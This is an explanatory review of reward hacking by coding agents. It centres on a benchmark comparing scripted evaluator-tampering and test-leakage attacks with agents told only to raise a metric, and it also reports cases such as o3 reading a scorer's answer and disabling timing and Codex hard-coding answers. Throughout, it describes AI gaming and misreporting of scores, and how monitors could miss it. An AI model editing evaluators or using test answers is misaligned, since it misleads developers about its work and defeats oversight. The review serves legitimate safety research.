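# Do coding agents told only to improve a metric cheat? Natural reward hacking compared with scripted attacks

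## What can go wrong when a coding agent is told to improve a score?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and edits files and runs programs until it decides a task is done. Developers often give such an agent a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a classifier or the speed of a program. The agent can raise the score by doing better work, but in many set-ups it can also do so by changing the code that computes the score or by using the answers to the test. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose.

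Researchers study this cheating in two ways. Some write a cheat themselves and run it to see whether it works. Others give an agent an ordinary task without mentioning cheating and watch what it does.

### How a coding agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the fairly simple program around the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. It stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool, whether or not the job is finished.

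According to Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to fix failing tests might run them, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. It can access every file in the project folder, called its workspace, and run any command that the user could type. The tests are usually in the workspace too, so the agent could make a failing test pass by either repairing the program or changing the test. The next test run would give the same output in both cases.

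### Why the evaluator sits within reach

Machine learning has its own version of this problem, which starts with how developers divide their data. They train the model on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions, and keep a test set out of both steps so that they can measure the final model fairly. They split the data because, as Google's *Datasets* explains, success on new examples is stronger evidence of a model's fitness than success on the examples it learned from.

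The evaluator is the code that loads the test examples, collects the model's predictions, counts the correct ones and reports the score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) points out that in machine-learning engineering, the evaluator is often a script in the agent's editable workspace. In the paper's tasks, the workspace contains a training script, an evaluation script and a reference version of the metric, and the agent may propose changes to any of them.

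An agent working in a loop has to know whether its last change helped, and the easiest way to tell it is to let it run the evaluator. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* recommends giving the agent checks it can run itself, the more quantitative the better. An agent can be allowed to run a script without being allowed to edit it, and a model can make predictions on test examples without access to the answers. But an ordinary project folder doesn't stop the agent from editing the script or reading the answers.

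### Three ways from 0.71 to 0.95

Suppose a lender has a classifier that predicts whether a borrower will repay. It gets 710 of the 1,000 past loans in the test set right, so the evaluator prints an accuracy of 0.71. The developer tells a coding agent to raise the test accuracy and leaves it running overnight. In the morning, the evaluator prints 0.95.

The agent may have built a better model. For example, it may have repaired some badly coded columns and switched to a learning method that suits the data, so the classifier now gets 950 loans right.

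The agent may also have edited the evaluator. A crude edit makes it print 0.95 regardless of the classifier's predictions. A subtler one makes it skip 253 of the 290 loans that the classifier gets wrong, which leaves 710 correct out of 747, or 0.95. Neither edit changes the classifier. Both are examples of evaluator tampering, which means changing how the score is computed or reported so that it no longer reflects the work.

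The remaining possibility is that the agent trained the classifier on the test answers. If the classifier has memorised 828 of the 1,000 loans and still gets 71 percent of the other 172 right, it gets 828 plus 122, or 950, right in total. Using held-out test data or its answers while building a model is called test-data leakage. The agent leaves the evaluator unchanged, and the evaluator calculates the score correctly.

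Keeping two scores helps tell these cases apart. The reported score is what the workspace's evaluator prints. The true score is what a trusted copy of the evaluator, kept where the agent cannot edit it, gives for the same work. The last column of the table shows the accuracy on loans not used in the project, which neither score measures directly.

| What the agent did | Reported score | True score | Accuracy on new loans |
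|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Built a better model | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.95 |
| Edited the evaluator | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Trained on the test answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.71 |

The trusted copy exposes the edited evaluator because the two scores differ by 0.24. It doesn't detect the leak, because it tests the classifier on the same 1,000 loans, and the memorised answers are still correct. The "true score" is therefore only an honest count of correct answers on those loans, and the classifier may still be useless on new applicants. To catch the leak, the developer needs a record of which files the training code opened, or loans that the agent never had.

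Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found this problem in a real product. They asked Claude Code and Codex to write a program that recognises Quran verses in noisy speech transcripts, with three runs for each agent and a scoring script that neither could edit. The Codex programs reached an error score roughly ten times lower than the Claude programs. But each Codex program contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, some of which were just the answer to one recording, while the Claude programs contained none. The scoring script made hard-coding easy because it printed the expected verses after every miss, and the instructions didn't forbid it. Rerunning the programs with a trusted copy of the script would not have exposed the hard-coding, because the scores would have been the same.

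The researchers then held back 107 of the 258 recordings, stopped printing the answers, told both agents about the hidden set and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coding disappeared, and so did Codex's big lead. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is impossible to tell which of them were responsible. Although Codex had memorised answers earlier, its new programs recognised and divided verses in the hidden recordings somewhat better than Claude's. However, one of them mistook ordinary speech for recitation, which lowered its score a lot.

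A log of opened files can miss a shortcut too. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built a task in which the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test data. The value to predict is the sum of a part that depends on the measured features, a fixed offset peculiar to each user, and noise:

value = signal from the features + user's offset + noise

The features contain no information about a user's offset. But an agent can still raise the public score, without opening the test answers, by averaging each user's values in the training data and applying the result to that user's test rows. A hidden set with new users exposes this trick, because the averages don't help the model predict offsets for users who weren't in the training data.

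### From a boat race to language models

The term is older than coding agents. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more numerical reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

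Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 such cases in *Specification gaming*. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. They call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without doing what the designers intended. They blame the objective rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do.

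They also described a separate problem, reward tampering, in which a system alters the stored objective itself. Their speculative examples were a traffic system that nudges drivers towards wanting easier destinations and a very advanced AI that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. A coding agent with the evaluator in its workspace could do the equivalent by editing one line of a file.

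*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) was an early example of scoring an agent in two ways. Each of its small test environments had a reward that the agent could see and a performance function that it could not. An agent that earned high reward but performed badly had found a gap between the two.

Language models know a great deal about what people want, whereas the boat agent had no idea what a race was. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes this contrast in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a report on tests of OpenAI's o3 and other models. In one test, the researchers asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which that program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely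 fast. When asked about the plan, o3 answered that it did not fit the user's intention.

METR's caveat about the word "reward" is that the boat agent was learning from its points, whereas a model under test receives nothing for its score and is not changed by the test. METR suggests that such models learned in training that cheating is rewarded, and that the habit carries over to tests that resemble the training. This is plausible, but METR inferred it without observing the training. This report uses "reward hacking" in its now usual sense of cheating on a scored task, whether or not the model receives a reward.

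The term "reward hacking" can also apply when an agent has neither tampered with the evaluator nor seen hidden answers. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses it whenever measured performance improves but the intended objective does not. The study tested agents that speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. Each agent tried to improve a kernel's speed as measured in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. By this measure, the first agent in their series reward-hacked in 55 percent of 38 cases.

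### Autoresearch

In one popular set-up, an agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row to try to improve a score. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released it in March 2026 as *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). The project has three files that matter. One contains the training code for a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. Another prepares the data and computes the score, and is marked "do not modify". The third contains the agent's instructions in plain English.

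The agent changes the training code, trains for five minutes and reads the score, which is the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of validation text (fewer is better). If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that one two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by about 11 percent. Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents could do the same for any metric that takes reasonably little compute to evaluate.

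The evaluator here is fixed mainly because the agent is told not to change it. Karpathy suggests running the agent with all permissions disabled so that it does not stop to ask. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a reader's notes on the code, says nothing technical prevents the agent from altering the evaluation function or removing the time limit. The writer concludes that the prompt is enough to prevent this, at least for this project and with Claude as the agent. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on one reader's impression of one project.

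Other designers build safeguards into the system instead of relying on the prompt. The system in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) measures every score outside the code that its agents may edit, so an agent gains nothing by printing a false score or running time. By contrast, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) deliberately studies agents that can read and modify the program that checks them. Their hacks are often whole programs with several steps.

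Locking the file doesn't prevent overfitting. An agent that tests a hundred changes a night on the same data and keeps whatever scores best will keep some that were merely lucky on that data, even if no one intends to cheat. Prasad and colleagues isolated this problem with a task in which every label is a coin flip. No honest method can beat 50 percent on it except by chance, so an agent that scores well above 50 percent has fitted the particular labels in the public test.

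### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Suppose the lender wants to know how far to trust the 0.95. Researchers could run a scripted attack, which is a cheating action they write in advance and execute regardless of what the model would have chosen. They write the edit that skips 253 loans and apply it in 100 fresh copies of the workspace, and the reported score rises to 0.95 in all 100. This shows that the workspace is open to tampering. But the model made no choice in any of those runs, so the 100 percent success rate doesn't measure how often the model would tamper.

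To measure how often an agent cheats, researchers need to observe its natural behaviour, meaning what it does of its own accord under an ordinary task prompt. They usually use a metric-improvement prompt, which tells the agent to raise a score and neither suggests nor forbids cheating. For example, they might run the agent 100 times with the words "raise the test accuracy" and count the runs in which it edits the evaluator. If it does so in 3 runs, the rate is 3 percent for that agent, prompt and workspace, and changing any of them could change the rate. A count of 0 would be ambiguous, because the agent may have no inclination to cheat or may be too weak to find a way.

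Atinafu and Cohen, who ran scripted and natural agents side by side, say that scripted attacks show what an agent "can do" and natural runs show what it "tends to do", and they want benchmarks to measure both. "Can do" is a slightly loose description of scripted attacks, since the script would work just as well with no model present. Scripted attacks test the workspace and its defences. The simplest defence is evaluator locking, which means scoring with an untouched copy of the evaluator that the agent cannot edit. The agent may still be able to rewrite the copy in its own folder, but this won't change its score, so a researcher who counts cheating has to decide whether to include such edits.

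## How was a scripted attacker compared with agents left to themselves?

In March 2026, Atinafu and Cohen, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, released RewardHackingAgents. It consists of three machine-learning tasks and a program that runs an agent on them and checks how the agent got its score. Earlier benchmarks for such agents mostly reported the final score and assumed that the scoring code was sound, which RewardHackingAgents tests.

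The researchers ran a scripted attacker, two ordinary agents and a do-nothing control on the same tasks under the same four sets of restrictions, for a total of 3,840 runs. They counted attempts and successes separately, so the results include cases where an agent edits its own copy of the evaluator, even if the edit can't change the score that counts.

### One run from start to finish

Atinafu and Cohen call a run an "episode". Here is how an episode might go in the credit-risk task, where the agent tries to improve a program that classifies borrowers.

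The runner, an ordinary program with no language model, copies the task's code and data into a new folder for each episode, so one agent's edits can't affect the next episode. The folder also contains leak files, which give away held-out information such as the test labels.

The agent then proposes patches, which are edits to particular files. Suppose one patch makes the classifier's decision trees deeper, and another makes the evaluation script skip most of the loans that the classifier gets wrong. The runner applies the patches, records which it accepted, and runs the training and evaluation scripts. The deeper trees don't help, so the classifier still gets 71 percent of the loans right, but the edited script prints 0.95.

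Meanwhile, logging code inside the running program records every file the scripts read or write, which script did so, and whether the file belongs to the training, validation, test or leak data. The evaluation script has to open the test data, but the training script should not. If the training script tries to open a test or leak file, the episode counts as a leakage attempt, even if the restrictions block the read. In this example, the training script doesn't try to open either kind of file.

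Next, the runner checks the evaluator's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character of the file does. The changed hash shows that the agent edited the evaluation script, but not whether the edit did any harm. To check that, the runner scores the trained model again with the task's reference version of the metric and gets 0.71. Because the hash has changed and the two scores differ by 0.24, the runner labels the episode as evaluator tampering.

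An episode can also be labeled as leakage, an attempt blocked by the restrictions, no compromise, or an inconclusive mismatch.

The second score is more secure in some runs than in others. The agent may edit the reference metric in its folder as well as the evaluator, and Atinafu and Cohen guarantee a clean copy of the metric from outside the folder only when restrictions lock the evaluator.

### Why a mismatch alone is inconclusive

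Sometimes the two scores differ even though the evaluator's hash is unchanged and the training script has read nothing forbidden. The runner then labels the episode "metric drift inconclusive" and doesn't count it as cheating.

The evaluation script and the reference metric are separate pieces of code, so their scores can differ even if the agent has changed neither, for example when one drops loans with a missing income and the other counts them as errors. Atinafu and Cohen suggest two other causes: wrong labels in the test set and small differences between copies of a dataset. The first is hard to follow, because a wrong label should affect both scores equally if both scripts read the same test file. Still, it is sensible not to treat every mismatch as cheating, because that would flag agents that had done nothing wrong. The control runs show that this would have happened.

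Some cheating may go uncounted under this rule. An agent could change a file that the evaluation script relies on without changing the script itself. The script's hash would stay the same, and a gap between the scores might be the only sign of cheating.

### The tasks and the models

Besides credit risk, the tasks are CIFAR-10, in which a program sorts small photographs into ten categories such as ships and frogs, and SST-2, in which it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The credit-risk program uses decision trees, and the other two use neural networks. The data also come in different file formats, because the researchers wanted to see both kinds of cheating across varied projects. All three tasks are still classification problems with a fixed test set.

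Two language models took the agent's role. The smaller is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *TinyLlama* that it can handle 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Its first version solved 9 percent of HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems. The experiment used a version trained further for conversation. According to the model card, the developers' page about the model, this training used synthetic dialogues generated by ChatGPT and then answers ranked by GPT-4.

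The larger model is Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in February 2024. It has 7.7 billion parameters, according to the Qwen model card. In the team's tests, the version without chat training scored 36 percent on the HumanEval coding test, compared with 6.7 percent for TinyLlama and 67 percent for GPT-4. The chat version scored 60 on a test of planning and tool use, compared with 86 for GPT-4 Turbo.

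Atinafu and Cohen describe one of their two models as a lightweight chat model and the other as stronger. That comparison is fair, but neither model was close to the frontier in March 2026. By August, Prasad and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for cheating.

### The attacker, the control and the natural agents

The scripted attacker carries out a prepared suite of attacks on both the evaluator and the test data.

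The control applies no patches. The runner still trains and scores the original program, so any alarm in a control run is false.

The two natural agents, `naive_hf` and `instruction_hf`, are told to improve a metric and can patch the same files as the attacker. The paper doesn't explain how the two differ.

For each combination of model and restrictions, the researchers ran the scripted attacker for 40 episodes on each of the three tasks, or 120 in total. They ran the control and each of the two natural agents for the same number of episodes. With two models and four sets of restrictions, that made 960 scripted episodes, 960 control episodes and 1,920 natural episodes.

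### Four regimes

Atinafu and Cohen call each set of restrictions a "trust regime". The table shows how often the scripted attacker succeeded by each route. The results were the same for both models, as expected when a script makes all the choices.

| Regime | Restrictions | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mutable` | None | 100% | 100% |
| `evalhashlock` | A clean outside copy of the evaluator computes the score | 0% | 100% |
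| `train_deny` | The training script can't read test or leak files | 100% | 0% |
| `full_locked` | Both of the above | 0% | 0% |

The name `evalhashlock` is a little misleading because the agent can still edit the evaluator in its folder. Under `train_deny`, by contrast, the runner blocks the training script from opening forbidden files. The script gets a permission error when it tries, and the log records the attempt as denied. This happened in every scripted episode under `train_deny` and `full_locked`.

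If success by either route counts, the attacker succeeded in every episode in the first three regimes (95 percent confidence interval 97 to 100 percent) and in none in the last (0 to 3 percent). Each cell had 120 episodes.

A developer who adopts only one of the defences is not protected against an attacker who tries both routes. Atinafu and Cohen conclude that tampering and leakage behave like "independent failure modes", each of which needs its own defence. This is expected, since each regime blocks the route it was built to block. The runs confirm that the defences work against these particular scripts.

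### What the agents did on their own

The natural agents attempted evaluator tampering in half of their episodes, with either model behind them. The log recorded no leakage attempts at all.

An episode counts as a tampering attempt if the agent proposes or applies a patch that modifies the evaluation script or otherwise changes how the score is computed or reported. An agent can meet this definition without intending to cheat, which is one reason to be careful with the 50 percent figure.

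In `mutable` and `train_deny`, where the evaluator in the agent's folder determines the score, the overall rate of compromise was also 50 percent, or about 120 of the 240 episodes for each model in each regime. In `evalhashlock` and `full_locked`, it was zero. The paper's abstract describes locking as eliminating tampering attempts, which is imprecise because the agents could still propose edits. The results section describes a fall in compromise.

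The compromised runs also stood out in the scores. When agents could edit the evaluator, reported scores were often well above the reference scores. The difference was about zero in the regimes where agents couldn't affect the scoring, because there the runner sets the reported score equal to the trusted one.

The attacker and the natural agents differed most under `evalhashlock`. The attacker still succeeded every time by using the test data, while the natural agents never succeeded because editing the evaluator no longer worked and they didn't try anything else. Under `train_deny`, the natural agents did exactly as well as with no restrictions, because it blocked something they weren't doing.

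Locking the evaluator would have been enough for these agents, because they left the test data alone. The scripted attacks show that it would not stop a later agent that did use the test data.

### What the control runs caught

The detectors raised no false alarms in the 960 control episodes, so the unedited tasks don't set them off. These episodes don't show whether the detectors would flag an agent that edits the evaluation script for a harmless reason, because the control never edits anything and so can't change the hash.

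The control produced some unexplained mismatches. In the `mutable` regime, the reported and reference scores disagreed in 7 of the 120 episodes listed under TinyLlama (5.8 percent) and in 4 of the 120 listed under Qwen (3.3 percent). This difference means little, since neither model was changing any code.

Atinafu and Cohen point out that mismatches can appear only in regimes where the evaluator reports its own score, which explains why there were none under `evalhashlock` and `full_locked`. But the evaluator also reports its own score under `train_deny`, where the control had no mismatches in 240 episodes. If mismatches were equally likely in `mutable` and `train_deny`, all 11 would fall in `mutable` only about once in 2,000 tries. The difference between the two regimes probably has a cause other than chance, which the paper doesn't identify.

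### What the locks cost

Using the control runs as a baseline, Atinafu and Cohen found that `full_locked` increased the median running time by about 2 percent over `mutable`. With the natural agents, the regimes that lock the evaluator increased it by 25 to 31 percent. Denying access to the test data added a few percent at most.

The researchers attribute the slowdown to how much the agents do during a run. The control makes no changes, so there is little to check. A natural agent tries more patches and triggers more evaluations, which in the locked regimes lead to additional trusted checks and calculations. The slowdown was general rather than the result of a few very slow runs.

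If this explanation is right, the overhead depends on how often the runner calls the trusted evaluator. A developer could reduce it by letting the agent use its own evaluator while it works and using the trusted one only for the final score. But the agent would then choose which changes to keep based on scores it might have corrupted.

Even a 31 percent overhead seems acceptable for a benchmark whose results people will quote. It may matter more to someone running hundreds of experiments a night, although the low overhead in the control runs suggests that most of it comes from repeated checking rather than the lock itself.

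### The researchers' conclusion and the limits they name

Atinafu and Cohen conclude that researchers can use a benchmark to measure the integrity of an evaluation instead of assuming it. They want researchers to publish each score with a label showing whether the agent obtained it honestly, backed by the record of patches and file accesses. They also think companies could use the same distinction between protecting the evaluator and protecting the data when assessing their own automated systems, though the details may differ.

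The results also support running scripted and natural agents side by side. A developer who saw only the scripted runs would think tampering and leakage were equally pressing, while one who saw only the natural runs might leave the test data unprotected.

The study covers only three tasks, two models and agents that work by proposing patches. The researchers exclude attempts to break out of the operating system, corruption of the training data, and subtle manipulation of the metric that doesn't change the evaluator's hash. Even `full_locked` therefore defends against only two specific ways of cheating.

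The count of zero leakage attempts may be too low, because the logging code runs inside the same process as the task and can miss a file that a separate process reads. If a training script launched another program to copy the test answers, the log might not record it. The code that blocks forbidden reads runs in the same process, so the copy might get past `train_deny` too. Atinafu and Cohen propose to close this gap by monitoring file access at the operating-system level.

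They also want to check more of what a score depends on, including configuration files and saved models. Some saved-model formats can run code when a program opens them, so a clean evaluator that loaded such a file could end up running the agent's code. They also propose using the integrity labels in training, so that agents learn to do well on a task without compromising the evaluation.

The researchers ask readers to treat the natural-agent results as behaviour under the study's prompts and tasks, and "not as a universal claim about all LLM agents". Later papers have tended to cite the number without that qualification. For example, Prasad and colleagues say the study found evaluator manipulation in about 50 percent of natural-agent episodes, without naming the models.

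## What does tampering in half of the episodes show?

Atinafu and Cohen's 50 percent figure does not establish that an agent left alone with an editable evaluator has an even chance of cheating. The same figure could arise even if neither agent had an even chance of cheating, and an agent can meet the experiment's definition of tampering without doing anything that a developer would call cheating.

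### Two agents in one average

The 50 percent tampering rate combines two agents, `naive_hf` and `instruction_hf`. They ran equal numbers of episodes, so the combined rate is the simple average of their separate rates, and many different pairs of rates would give the same average.

| One agent tampers in | The other tampers in | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of episodes | 50% of episodes | 50% |
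| 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

The paper's text gives only the combined tampering rate for the two agents. Both may tamper half the time, in which case a developer runs the same risk with either. There are some reasons to suspect that one always tampers and the other never does, which would let a developer avoid the problem by choosing the right agent, but this is an inference.

The two models tampered at the same rate, although they differ a lot in ability. In the Qwen team's tests, its model solved about five times as many short Python problems as TinyLlama. The matching rates would be a little surprising if they depended on the models' own choices. The scripted attacker's results were the same for both models because a script determined its actions. Perhaps the program around the model, for example a fixed template for patches, similarly determined the tampering rate in the natural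 runs.

The tampering also succeeded suspiciously often. Where agents could edit the evaluator, the rates of attempts and compromise were both about 50 percent, so most attempts must have succeeded. An edited script succeeds only if it runs without crashing and prints a score that differs from the reference. TinyLlama is weak at programming, yet it seems to have managed this in most of its attempts. Either the edits were trivial or the surrounding program did much of the editing.

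Differences between the three tasks can't alone explain why agents tampered in half of the episodes. If agents always tampered on some tasks and never on the others, the rate would be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

None of this is conclusive, because two models may simply respond alike to the same prompt, and changing a printed number is much easier than solving a programming problem.

Prasad and colleagues judged 57.1 percent of runs by seven agents to be reward hacking, but the rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is misleading because 99 of its 178 runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8 percent. Similarly, an agent may never tamper with the evaluator simply because it seldom produces a working patch.

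### What chance allows

The reported tampering rates are consistent with each episode being a fair coin toss. The paper gives the rates as "about 50%" and 0.5, not as exact counts, and any count from 109 to 131 in 240 episodes rounds to 0.5. Coin tosses would land in that range about 86 percent of the time, and they would do so for both models in both unlocked regimes more often than not. Exactly 120 tampering episodes in all four cases would be strong evidence against coin tosses, which would produce that count about 5 percent of the time in one case and less than once in 100,000 times in all four.

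The repeated 0.5 is unremarkable unless tampering occurred in exactly half of the episodes each time. If it did, by far the likelier explanation is that tampering always happens in some cases and never in others.

Tampering in 120 of 240 episodes gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 56 percent, assuming that the episodes are independent and that each has the same chance of tampering. If one agent always tampers and the other never does, the interval is meaningless. Rerunning the same two agents would give 50 percent every time, while a third agent could tamper in anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of its episodes. For conclusions about agents in general, the sample size is two agent designs, however many episodes each one runs.

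The zero for leakage needs similar care. Each model ran 240 natural episodes in each regime, and the log recorded no leakage attempt in any of them. That doesn't make the true rate zero. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for proportions, gives this upper limit when the count is zero:

upper limit = 3.84 / (number of episodes + 3.84)

Here 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence. With 240 episodes the limit is 3.84 / 243.84, or about 1.6 percent. Pooling all 1,920 natural episodes lowers it to 0.2 percent.

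These limits also depend on the episodes being independent. Each group of 240 consists of 40 repeats of six combinations of agent and task. If the model always picks the most probable next word, all 40 repeats of a combination may produce the same patch. In the worst case, each group has only six independent observations, and the upper limit is 3.84 / 9.84, or 39 percent. The correct upper limit is probably between 1.6 and 39 percent, depending on how much the repeats varied.

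The log does not record files read by separate processes. This probably matters little here, because models this weak are unlikely to have written training scripts that launch other programs to copy the answers. It would matter more with stronger agents.

A likelier problem is that the models couldn't use the test data. An agent has to notice the relevant file, load it, match its labels to the right examples and feed them into training. Tampering with the evaluator may require changing only one line. The difference between half and zero could therefore reflect how hard each cheat is rather than any preference between them.

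### Edits that aren't cheats

The experiment's broad definition of a tampering attempt also covers honest edits. For example, if the lender's evaluator counts every loan with a missing income as an error, an agent might reasonably consider this a bug and drop those loans from the calculation. An agent might also load the training file by mistake while rewriting the script, so that the evaluator tests the classifier on loans it was trained on. Both edits raise the reported score, and the second makes it worthless, but an agent could make either one without trying to cheat.

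Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an agent can change test files without cheating. They gave agents programming problems in folders with an editable test script, and one of their detectors flagged any change to the test files. Three commercial agents attempted 145 unambiguous problems, and this detector flagged only Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini edited the script once and deleted it five times (or six; the paper gives both figures), but its solution was correct every time.

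The deletions came after the tests had passed, and the researchers think Gemini had learned in training to clean up its own test files. They did class the edit as reward hacking because it removed a time limit, even though the solution also passed the original script. Gemini tampered on about 4 percent of the problems if every change to the test files counts, but it gained nothing from those changes.

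Atinafu and Cohen's rule for a successful compromise is stricter than this, because it also requires the reported and reference scores to differ. This excludes most edits that only tidy the code. In the unlocked control runs with unexplained mismatches, the scores disagreed in 11 of 240 episodes, so a harmless edit would coincide with such a mismatch only about one time in 20. Harmless edits therefore can't explain a compromise rate of 50 percent, but repairs and blunders could, because they change the score.

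Comparing scores can also fail if the agent edits the reference metric. If it changes the evaluator and the reference in the same way, the scores agree and the tampering goes unnoticed. If it makes a harmless edit to the evaluator but breaks the reference, the runner records a compromise that didn't happen. Only the locked regimes guarantee a clean reference, but there the runner replaces the reported score with the trusted one. So, as the paper describes it, the experiment never compared an edited evaluator's output with a score that was certain to be clean.

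The do-nothing control can't help separate honest edits from dishonest ones. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, built the kind of comparison needed. They studied agents that rewrite their own harness, the program that runs the model and records its results. They had GPT 5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into real changes these agents had made. Both edits in a pair are in the same place and appear to do the same job, but only one breaks a rule, for example by overwriting a score before saving it.

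A detector that flags every edit at that place would catch all the tampered versions and wrongly flag all the honest ones, so it would be right about half the time. Claude Opus 5, which read the code, was right 90.4 percent of the time. Atinafu and Cohen's check of the evaluator's hash can't distinguish tampered versions from honest ones, and no one has measured how well their full procedure does on honest edits that change the score.

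It is also unclear whether the agents kept trying to tamper when the runner locked the evaluator. They may have kept editing their own copies, in which case the lock made the edits harmless without changing the agents' behaviour. If they stopped, something about the locked set-up must have affected what they did or what the runner recorded.

### What a small chat model can intend

"Tampering" suggests that someone knew what they were doing. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute warn against assuming this about AI systems. They compare studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

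Attempts to teach apes sign language looked very successful until Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim, documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. He also considered a duller explanation, that the apes' sentences were signs made more or less at random until they got food or tickles. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to state and test dull explanations too.

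In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, the dullest explanation is that the agent chose at random among the three files it may change. If each patch is equally likely to go to any of them, the chance that at least one of *k* patches hits the evaluation script is:

1 − (2/3)^*k*

The chance of at least one tampering attempt is 33 percent with one patch, 56 percent with two and 70 percent with three. An agent that isn't trying to raise the score could therefore reach an attempt rate of about half within two patches.

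Random choice doesn't explain why the reported scores were often well above the reference scores, because blind edits should crash the script or lower the score at least as often as they raise it. The edits probably did push the score upward, but a model could make such edits without planning to deceive anyone. A weak model that is told to improve a metric and shown the file that computes it may just change the file. It may have no useful grasp of the difference between improving a classifier and improving the number printed about it. This seems the most plausible explanation for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and perhaps for one with 7.7 billion.

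Stronger agents provide more evidence because they write about what they are doing. Prasad and colleagues had a language model read the runs that both of their judges had classified as reward hacking and look for signs that the agent had recognised the problem. It found such signs in 88 to 100 percent of these runs for six of the seven agents. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47 percent of its 34 runs.

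Such text is useful evidence, but its absence doesn't prove that an agent was honest. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned it in their written reasoning only 20 to 30 percent of the time.

Intent matters for predicting what an agent will do elsewhere. A confused model may stop editing the evaluator once it is capable enough to improve the classifier, whereas a model that edits it knowingly may get better at hiding the edit. Intent matters much less to the lender, who gets a false score of 0.95 either way. Wang and colleagues define tampering by what an edit does to the code, regardless of intent. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the resulting rate as a measure of dishonesty.

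### What survives, and what would settle the rest

The experiment shows that agents edit an editable evaluator without any suggestion that they should. A file's hash changes only when its contents change, and the detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes. The 50 percent is an average over two equal groups, so at least one of the agents must have made such edits in about half of its episodes or more. The argument for locking the evaluator also holds, because a lock protects the score from repairs and mistakes as well as from cheating.

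Some of the open questions could be answered without new runs. Atinafu and Cohen's system records every patch, so they could publish exact counts for each agent and task, which would show whether one agent did all the tampering. They or someone else could also read a sample of the patches. If they checked 50 flagged episodes by hand and found three false positives, the true share of false positives could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent. That range is wide, but it would be precise enough to tell whether most of the edits were cheats or accidents.

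New control runs could test the labels by applying honest edits to the evaluation script, including real bug fixes that change the score, and counting how many the runner labels as tampering. The runner should keep a clean reference outside the workspace in every regime. In the locked regimes, it should also run the agent's edited evaluator and record what it prints, to show what the edit would have done.

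Another control would give the same agents the same files but ask them only to add comments to the code. If they change how the evaluator computes the score just as often, the instruction to raise a metric isn't causing the edits.

To test whether the surrounding program matters more than the model, Prasad and colleagues ran two of their models in a second program, OpenCode. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 50.9 percent in Codex and 58.0 percent in OpenCode. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 71.1 percent in Claude Code and 67.0 percent in OpenCode. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the program made no clear difference in these tests. It could still matter a great deal for much weaker models, which depend more on the program to turn their text into a working patch.

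The zero for leakage may only mean that the agents were unable to use the leak files. Researchers could test this by telling the same agents outright to use them. If the agents fail, the zero is no evidence of restraint. If they succeed, the zero becomes much more informative, although researchers would still need varied episodes and a log that covers separate processes. Repeating the natural runs with models that can easily carry out both cheats would also remove much of this doubt.

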